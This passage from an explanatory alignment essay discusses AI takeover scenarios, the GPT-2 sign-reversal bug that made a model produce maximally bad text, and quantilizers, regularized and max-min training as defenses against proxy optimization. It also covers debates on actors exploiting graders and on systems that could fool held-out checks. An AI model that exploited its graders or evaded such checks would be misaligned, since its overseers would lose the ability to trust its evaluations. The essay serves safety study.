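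Whether a slight preference for human survival is enough to save people also depends on how the AI weighs lives against resources. The same commenter imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and can get 1,000 points from a star. It would lose as many points by killing 8 billion people as it could get from 8 million stars, so it would accept a short delay to spare them if the delay lost it fewer stars than that. But a delay that lost it only a billionth of everything it could ever reach might lose it a whole galaxy of around 100 billion stars. Those stars are worth over 10,000 times as many points as the lives, so the AI would not wait. A slight preference is enough only if it is slight relative to everything the AI could have, or if each additional galaxy matters less to the AI than the last.

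The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what training produces. Christiano expects a messy mix of preferences, some of them probably kind, and points out that humans, the only intelligent species we know, spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness depended on particular accidents of evolution and that very few possible sets of preferences include caring about people in the right way. Soares also doesn't foresee the long fights over resources that Christiano considers the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

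Christiano's argument about tiny preferences also applies to spite. If sparing people takes almost no resources, so does harming them, and a trace of spite could matter as much as a trace of kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI that picked up preferences from everything people talk about would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something biased it toward the things people like. Christiano thinks spite is much less likely than kindness, because an AI gains nothing from spite during training, while appearing kind to people helps it.

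### A bug that reversed the score

An indifferent process can also aim at the worst outcome by mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at OpenAI, where researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in ways people preferred, such as with positive sentiment. A reward model scored the continuations, and a KL penalty kept them close to ordinary language.

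Normally, training maximized the score minus a penalty for departing from normal language, U − β × KL. The bug reversed the sign of this whole expression and also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals canceled out for the penalty, so training maximized −U − β × KL, and the model wrote fluent text with the lowest scores it could get. If the bug had reversed only the whole expression, training would have rewarded the model for departing from normal language, and it would have produced gibberish.

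Ziegler and colleagues had instructed human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. They call the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

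Nobody involved wanted this output, and the training process was still indifferent to the designers' interests. It acted like an adversary because it maximized the opposite of a fairly good measure of what they wanted.

Such a reversal does more harm when the measure is better. In the earlier example with a million options and normal errors, choosing the lowest score instead of the highest would give an average V of −3.4. With heavy-tailed errors, the average would be only −0.06, because the lowest score would nearly always come from a huge negative error. If the score measured V perfectly, the lowest score would belong to the worst option in the set, with an average V of −4.9.

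### Near misses

This generalizes to the near-miss argument that a system close to human values but wrong about one crucial sign or term could produce a worse outcome than a system whose aims have nothing to do with people. In the table of lives above, the paperclip maximizer leaves V at 0. The system that counts people, which captures part of what the designer cares about, leaves V at −2,000. The system with a complete account of welfare but a reversed sign leaves it at −50,000.

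A missing term doesn't always have this effect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day forever. They regard this as a catastrophe, but not one that resembles an enemy's work. A near miss is worse than an empty world only if the system keeps or creates beings who can suffer, and the error makes their suffering either useful to the system or too unimportant to the system for it to avoid.

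In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. As a design principle, he proposes keeping AI designs far from any that would have such an outcome. An AI that maximizes V violates this principle because flipping one sign would make it minimize V. It is also open to extortion, since someone could find the outcome it rates lowest and threaten to cause it.

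One apparent fix is to add a decoy to the AI's objective by defining the worst possible event as a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If a stray error reverses the objective, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks the plain version would fail because the AI would remove the decoy from any successor it built, since nobody would ever write the code if the AI's objective didn't mention it. A more complicated version uses an event that would happen occasionally anyway, and gives it just enough weight for the AI to make a small effort to prevent it.

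He prefers never giving an early AI a full account of human values, especially of the things people consider worse than death. Instead, the AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect its operators hadn't approved. If people label examples for it, they could give death and everything worse than death the same label. Reversing the AI's objective would then not single out anything worse than death. The GPT-2 bug fits this reasoning, because the raters' instructions had marked one kind of text as especially bad and the reversed training pushed the model to produce it.

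One drawback of the proposal is that an AI without information about what people value most can't pursue it for them. The proposal is also harder to follow now than in 2017, because language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains a great deal of information about what people fear, whether or not their training scores measure it. Designers can still keep that information out of the objective, but they can no longer count on the system lacking it.

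### How likely are these cases?

Yudkowsky considers outcomes worse than extinction a much smaller target than extinction itself, because most simple objectives would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills everyone. To cause something worse, the AI would have to seek out particular, very bad outcomes. Greenblatt similarly thinks that if training gave an AI strange preferences about people, the result would probably be much less bad than deliberately maximized suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), however, argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both probability and severity. Their claim also covers incidental suffering, so it can be true even if reversed objectives are very rare.

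The GPT-2 bug shows that an objective can be reversed by accident, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that will happen. It took two sign errors at once, and anyone who had looked at the output would have noticed the problem. A similar error in a powerful system would be dangerous mainly if the system could act before anyone noticed, or could stop people from correcting it. Models trained to write insecure code became broadly malicious, though inconsistently, which suggests that training can partly reverse a system's behavior without any sign error.

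Yudkowsky and Soares argue that near misses are likely to be rare, because engineers skilled enough to give an AI every human value but one would almost certainly be skilled enough to keep it from acting until they had finished. This argument is persuasive for missing values but much less so for bugs. Ziegler's team knew how to train a model toward what people liked, but one faulty revision of the code trained it toward what people disliked.

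Even an unlikely outcome can matter if it is bad enough. In the table of lives, trying to build the welfare maximizer gains 500 if it works and loses 50,000 if the sign is reversed. On average, this beats building the paperclip maximizer only if the chance of a reversal is below about 1 percent. If each tormented life subtracted 10,000 instead of 100, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 10,000.

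## Should a designer plan as if an adversary chose the errors?

A designer seldom knows where her score's errors lie. If they are independent of the goal, a hard search does no worse, on average, than waste effort, but if they are concentrated in the worst options, the search can do almost as much damage as an adversary would. She can prepare for both cases by looking for a method that would still give a tolerable result if an adversary had chosen the errors. A guarantee proved on that assumption also holds for an indifferent search, because the adversary could have chosen any errors the search encounters.

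The adversary needs some limit, though, because no method would be safe if every action could hide an unlimited loss. The main proposals base the limit on ordinary behavior. People have seen enough of it to know that it rarely ends in disaster, so the things they do all the time can't hide much harm.

### Choosing at random among the best

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method of this kind in 2015, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

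Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, meaning harm that the score leaves out. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and as long as no cost is negative,

expected cost ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected cost.

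The proof uses nothing else about the costs, so it holds even if an adversary who knows the score and the value of q chooses them.

Suppose an AI system trades stocks, and one in a million of the trades a person would make sets off a crash that does $10 billion of damage. The expected cost of a person's trade is then $10,000. With q = 0.01, the system sets off a crash at most once in 10,000 trades on average, so the expected cost is at most $1 million per trade. A system that always picked the most profitable trade might cause a crash every time if crashes were profitable.

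The quantilizer's expected cost reaches its limit of $1 million only if all the dangerous trades are in the top 1 percent by score. If they are no more common there than elsewhere, the expected cost stays at $10,000. In this example, an adversary who decides where to put the dangerous trades can make the expected cost a hundred times what it would be if their placement were unrelated to the score.

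A smaller q raises the score but weakens the guarantee. The table assumes that ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution and that the ordinary expected cost is 0.01. The goal value V is the score minus the hidden cost.

| Actions sampled | Average score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed average V | Average V if costs are unrelated to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
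| Top half | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Top 10 percent | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| Top 3 percent | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 | 2.26 |
| Top 1 percent | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.66 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 | 3.36 |

A designer planning for the worst case would stop at around the top 3 percent, while one who was sure that the harms were unrelated to the score would narrow the selection further.

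Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher score with the same guarantee. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, an adversary can put all the hidden cost on that action and exceed the limit. The designer therefore does best by raising the highest-scoring actions to exactly 1/q times their old probability and dropping the others, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* points out that this rules out some natural compromises. An agent that maximizes the score minus a penalty for unusual actions still tends to settle on a single action, and the adversary can put the whole cost on that action.

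The guarantee depends on what kinds of errors are possible, and *When to use quantilization* examines the alternatives. If no hidden cost can exceed a known amount, maximizing may be better. In the table's setting, the best of a million actions scores about 4.9, so taking it would guarantee a V of about 2.9 if no cost could exceed 2.

If actions can also have hidden benefits, the guarantee disappears. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary actions do a million units of hidden harm and another 1 percent do a million units of hidden good. These cancel out on average, so ordinary behavior looks harmless. But if the harmful actions are the top-scoring 1 percent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of them every time. The only safe course is then to imitate ordinary behavior exactly. According to the essay, this is the realistic case for a fully general AI system, because small actions can have large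 consequences, good or bad, far in the future. The essay leaves open whether any important task is narrow enough for quantilizers.

Quantilizing also requires a trusted distribution that is actually trustworthy. A reader of the essay compared quantilizing to paying teachers a pass-or-fail bonus instead of paying them by test scores, arguing that good teachers who could pass anyway would have no reason to teach to the test. The reply was that if teachers know about the bonus, nothing limits how much they inflate their results. Once people adapt to the selection rule, they change the distribution it samples from, so the factor of 1/q multiplies a harm that has already increased.

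The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. A system that quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1 can make some sequence of ten actions 10 billion times as likely as it would otherwise be, so the guarantee is useless if the harm depends on the whole sequence. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of sequences of decisions, and finds that the cautious policy is not fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one.

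### Penalizing unfamiliar behavior

For systems that learn by trial and error, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a penalty with a similar purpose. They assume that the score has a correlation of r with the goal under the base policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under that policy, they proved that

gain in V ≥ [gain in U − √(1 − r²) × √D] / r,

where D is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy. They therefore train the system to maximize the score minus a multiple of √D. The theorem doesn't promise that V will rise. It does give the designer something to check, because if the right-hand side comes out positive, V must have gone up.

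D compares the situations a policy gets into as well as the actions it takes there. The usual penalty for language models compares only the actions. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single question, but they can be very different over a long task. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

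With this penalty, V rose above the baseline in all the simulations where training on the score alone had pushed it below. In traffic control, V reached −1,150, a gain about 84 percent as large as the one from training on the goal itself. The gain was 86 percent as large in glucose control but only 11 percent in pandemic response. Penalties on actions alone did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the glucose and pandemic simulations.

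These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers picked by looking at V. A designer who could measure V that well might not need the score.

### Letting an adversary choose the goal

Liu and colleagues build the adversary into the training. For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks the true goal under which that policy performs worst, from all goals whose correlation with the score is r. The system looks for the policy whose worst case is best, so they call the method max-min.

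The lowest V this adversary can cause is the bound from earlier, r × e − √(1 − r²) × √(D − e²), where e is the gain in the score. Under the base policy, the goal is r parts score and √(1 − r²) parts W, a component uncorrelated with the score. A change of policy is like a step of length √D. The step covers a distance e in the direction of the score, which leaves √(D − e²) at right angles to it. The adversary picks W to point directly opposite this remaining part of the step.

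With r = 0.8 and e = 1, the first term is 0.8. If D is 2, the second term is 0.6 × √1 = 0.6, so the designer is guaranteed a gain of at least 0.2. If D is 5, the second term is 0.6 × √4 = 1.2, and the guarantee falls to −0.4. The bound reaches zero at D = 2.78. Laidlaw's bound reaches zero at the same point, so both guarantee an improvement in the same cases, and the newer one only gives a better estimate of its size.

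If W were unrelated to the policy change, the second term would average zero and the expected gain would be 0.8 for any D. With D = 5, a designer who assumes an adversary plans for a possible loss of 0.4 instead of that expected gain. The more ways a policy can change, the less likely W is to point exactly the wrong way by chance, as with small steps in a design with many settings.

Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with Laidlaw's regularized training in the same simulations. In the table, 0 is the base policy's level. The worst case is the lowest V possible under any goal with the assumed correlation.

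| Simulation | V, regularized | V, max-min | Worst case, regularized | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The max-min policy had the better worst case in every simulation, but it did worse on the actual goal in three of the five. In the traffic, pandemic and tomato simulations, max-min did better than regularized training at most of the correlations tested when results were averaged over many randomly drawn goals. Max-min therefore loses some V if the goal is the one the researchers intended, but gains some on average if the goal could be anything that fits the correlation.

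Some of the improvement came from a more careful estimate of D. When Laidlaw's method used the same estimate, its V in the pandemic simulation rose to 1.2, almost as high as max-min's, and its worst case in the tomato simulation became better than max-min's.

Every worst case in the table is also below 0. By the formula, the base policy has a worst case of 0, since it changes nothing. A designer who cared only about the worst case would have been better off not training, and a perfect max-min search should have ended no lower than 0. These policies are safer than the alternatives tested, but they aren't guaranteed to improve on the base policy.

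The guarantees improved in a second version, where the adversary could only change the weights of several known features, such as speed or the distance between cars. The worst case under this limit was slightly better than the base policy, at +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic, and V was 16.5 and 3.7, respectively. When the adversary could also use features the score had left out, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Ruling out implausible goals thus recovers much of the lost performance, provided the designer has thought of the right features.

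The designer also has to choose r, and assuming a low correlation isn't always the cautious choice. In the tomato simulation, where the base policy had a V of 5.96 on the original scale, max-min training with r = 0.4 raised it to 8.24. V fell to 0.37 with r = 0.9, which relies too heavily on the score, and to 0.13 with r = 0.1. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown.

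The worst cases in the table leave out behavior that never occurs under the base policy, since the correlation doesn't limit how harmful that behavior could be. In the tomato simulation, the regularized policy spent about 1 part in 4,000 of its time in unfamiliar situations, and the max-min policy about 1 part in 100,000. If each such moment could do a million units of harm, the expected loss would be about 250 units for the regularized policy and 10 for the max-min policy. Even the smaller loss would be greater than everything the max-min policy gained.

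The researchers found no unfamiliar behavior under any method in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but they warn that their detection network may have missed rare events.

### Searching less

Stuart Armstrong's simpler lesson from his siren and marketing worlds is to limit the search. He suggests deciding in advance what counts as an acceptable world, then picking one at random from those that qualify. Siren and marketing worlds should be rare in that group because they have to meet very specific requirements that ordinary acceptable worlds don't.

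The designer could also search fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would probably include neither a marketing world nor a good one. Armstrong guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion, and a larger search is also more likely to find a marketing world. He prefers a reader's suggestion of taking the first acceptable world found.

He also suggests searching only over decisions that people already understand. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices about important matters lead to 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures, which is few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. Because the choices matter, a good future is much more likely to be among these than among 33 million random futures. The method fails if one of the choices is to switch on an AI that itself optimizes for the inspectors' approval.

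In the earlier example with a million options, the designer could limit the search by taking a random option with a score of at least 2. With normal errors, this gives an average V of about 1.3, compared with 3.4 for the top scorer. With heavy-tailed errors, it gives about 1.4, compared with 0.06. Limiting the search therefore lowers average V by 2.1 in the first case and raises it by 1.3 in the second, so it is better on average only if the designer thinks heavy tails are at least about 62 percent likely. If the danger were instead that the top scorer had a V of −100, a 2 percent chance of that would be enough to justify limiting the search.

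Unlike a quantilizer's guarantee, these figures depend on the draw being random. Limited search protects against rare bad options, but an adversary who could decide which acceptable option turned up first would choose the worst, with a V of about −1.9 or −3.3.

Sampling from the top-scoring options can also fail without an adversary. Armstrong points out that it doesn't help if every high-scoring option does serious hidden harm, in which case the designer has chosen a terrible score. One of his remedies is to make sure there is a safe way to get full marks. Suppose the task is to make one paperclip, the score can't go above one paperclip, and the AI has steel and simple tools. People could do this safely, so there are probably many similar safe plans, and a random choice among the successful plans is likely to pick one of them.

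The main complaint about cautious methods is that they are too weak for the tasks people need an advanced AI to do. One critic of quantilizers argued that they are practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that may use only log₂(1/q) bits to describe its strategy. With q = 0.01, that is less than 7 bits, while picking the best of a million options takes about 20. A designer who needs a result that ordinary behavior produces once in a billion tries has to set q near one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the harm expected from ordinary behavior.

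Competition adds to the problem, since a developer who limits the search may lose to one who doesn't.

### Building an agent that doesn't look for flaws

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks planning against an adversary is a mistake because the designer would have created the adversary herself. He considers an AI in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, and the actor's only goal is a high rating. If some plan would trick the grader into giving an absurdly high rating, the actor has an incentive to find it. Making the grader stricter changes which plans trick it but doesn't remove that incentive.

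Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son cares about working hard, and another cares about what his mother would judge to be hard work. At first the two boys behave alike. Then the second boy notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, thinks better of any plan that involves spending time near the teacher. The smarter he gets, the more flaws he finds in her judgment, until he is looking for an argument that would make her approve of anything. The first boy has no reason to exploit these flaws, because doing so wouldn't help him work hard.

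In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He objects to agents that are motivated by the grade, but not to using a grade in training. People use imperfect grades to raise children who care about things other than grades. He also doubts that quantilizing would fix the actor-grader design, because the designer would still have to find a trusted distribution and a cutoff under which most of the remaining plans were good. He thinks an agent that searches every possible plan is at a competitive disadvantage, since it has to put effort into protecting its evaluation from its own search.

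Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how the mother is supposed to raise a boy like the first one. She has to teach him using her own fallible judgment, and may end up with a boy who loves difficult work and keeps signing up for harder courses as his grades fall. If developers wanted an AI to value diamonds but once rewarded it by mistake for a picture of one, it could learn to value pictures of diamonds, and would pursue them as competently as it would have pursued diamonds.

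Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect to work. He gives the example of a kind man who becomes abusive only in one vacation home. If the man knows this about himself, he stays away from the house. Similarly, an agent that cares about diamonds wants to avoid its own mistakes about them, whereas an agent that cares about the grade wants to find the grader's mistakes.

Shah is not convinced that the difference is so clear. He imagines an AI that values diamonds and finds that it can save energy by letting in some impurities. It then has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Because it has a strong incentive to save energy, its plans test the limits of its own concept of a diamond, much as an actor's plans test a grader. If it draws the line where the designer wouldn't, it won't see that as a mistake. Shah also thinks a grader could be good enough without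 being perfect, if the actor couldn't find its remaining flaws.

Both describe an AI without hostile intent. Turner's agent is safer if its values are close enough to the designer's for it to recognize most of its harmful errors as errors. The man in the example avoids the house because the rest of his values are good and he knows about the problem. If the flaw were in the values he used to judge himself, he would have no reason to stay away.

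### Is AI alignment like computer security?

Yudkowsky has long argued that people who design powerful AI need what security experts call a security mindset. In two dialogues from 2017, he contrasts it with ordinary paranoia, which means thinking of possible attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer better protects the file containing everyone's passwords. One with a security mindset stores the passwords only in a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse, so even a thief who gets the file learns little. The second design doesn't depend on having thought of every way to steal the file.

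He applies this to AI because a strong search reaches unusual cases that normal use never would, where a small flaw can matter a great deal. But he argues that designers shouldn't run a computation that is looking for ways to hurt them, even if they expect to stop it. He compares doing so to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. He and Turner agree that designers should avoid this, but they disagree about how much can go wrong with an AI that has slightly wrong values and isn't looking for a way around its designer.

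Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, rejected the security analogy in a 2023 critique of Yudkowsky. He argued that security is unusual among technical fields because intelligent opponents are already looking for weaknesses. An AI designer has no such opponent unless training has already produced one. Pope also thinks that intuitions about rockets or encryption apply poorly to neural networks, which often tolerate crude changes that would ruin a rocket or an encryption scheme.

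Some experiments on trained systems support Pope. Wang and colleagues found that their reward models hardly penalized a language model for agreeing with users' mistakes, but training did little to exploit this. A security engineer would have had to assume that an attacker would exploit it, but a designer who faces only training pressure might reasonably fix other flaws first.

A search can end up using the worst flaw even without an adversary. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, where very large errors occur almost only in worthless options, a blind search picks the single worst of a million options more than half the time. A designer would have been right to plan for an adversary in that case, even though none existed.

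How much caution a score needs therefore depends partly on how strongly something is optimizing for it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes this point about AI systems that help train or check another system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained on the helper's output or if it understands its own situation. It is less likely to if its training has little to do with the helper's output, as with a tool that inspects a network for signs of a learned optimizer. The risk also rises with the main system's abilities and the computing power available for finding an exploit.

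A designer could plan as if an adversary chose the errors in the score used for training, and keep a separate check out of training. The check may have flaws too, but training won't steer the system toward them. She would have to limit how often she uses the check, because retraining after every failure and keeping the first version that passes selects for versions that fool it. Ten retries select far more weakly than a million training steps, but a system with information about the check and the goal of passing it could defeat it on the first try.
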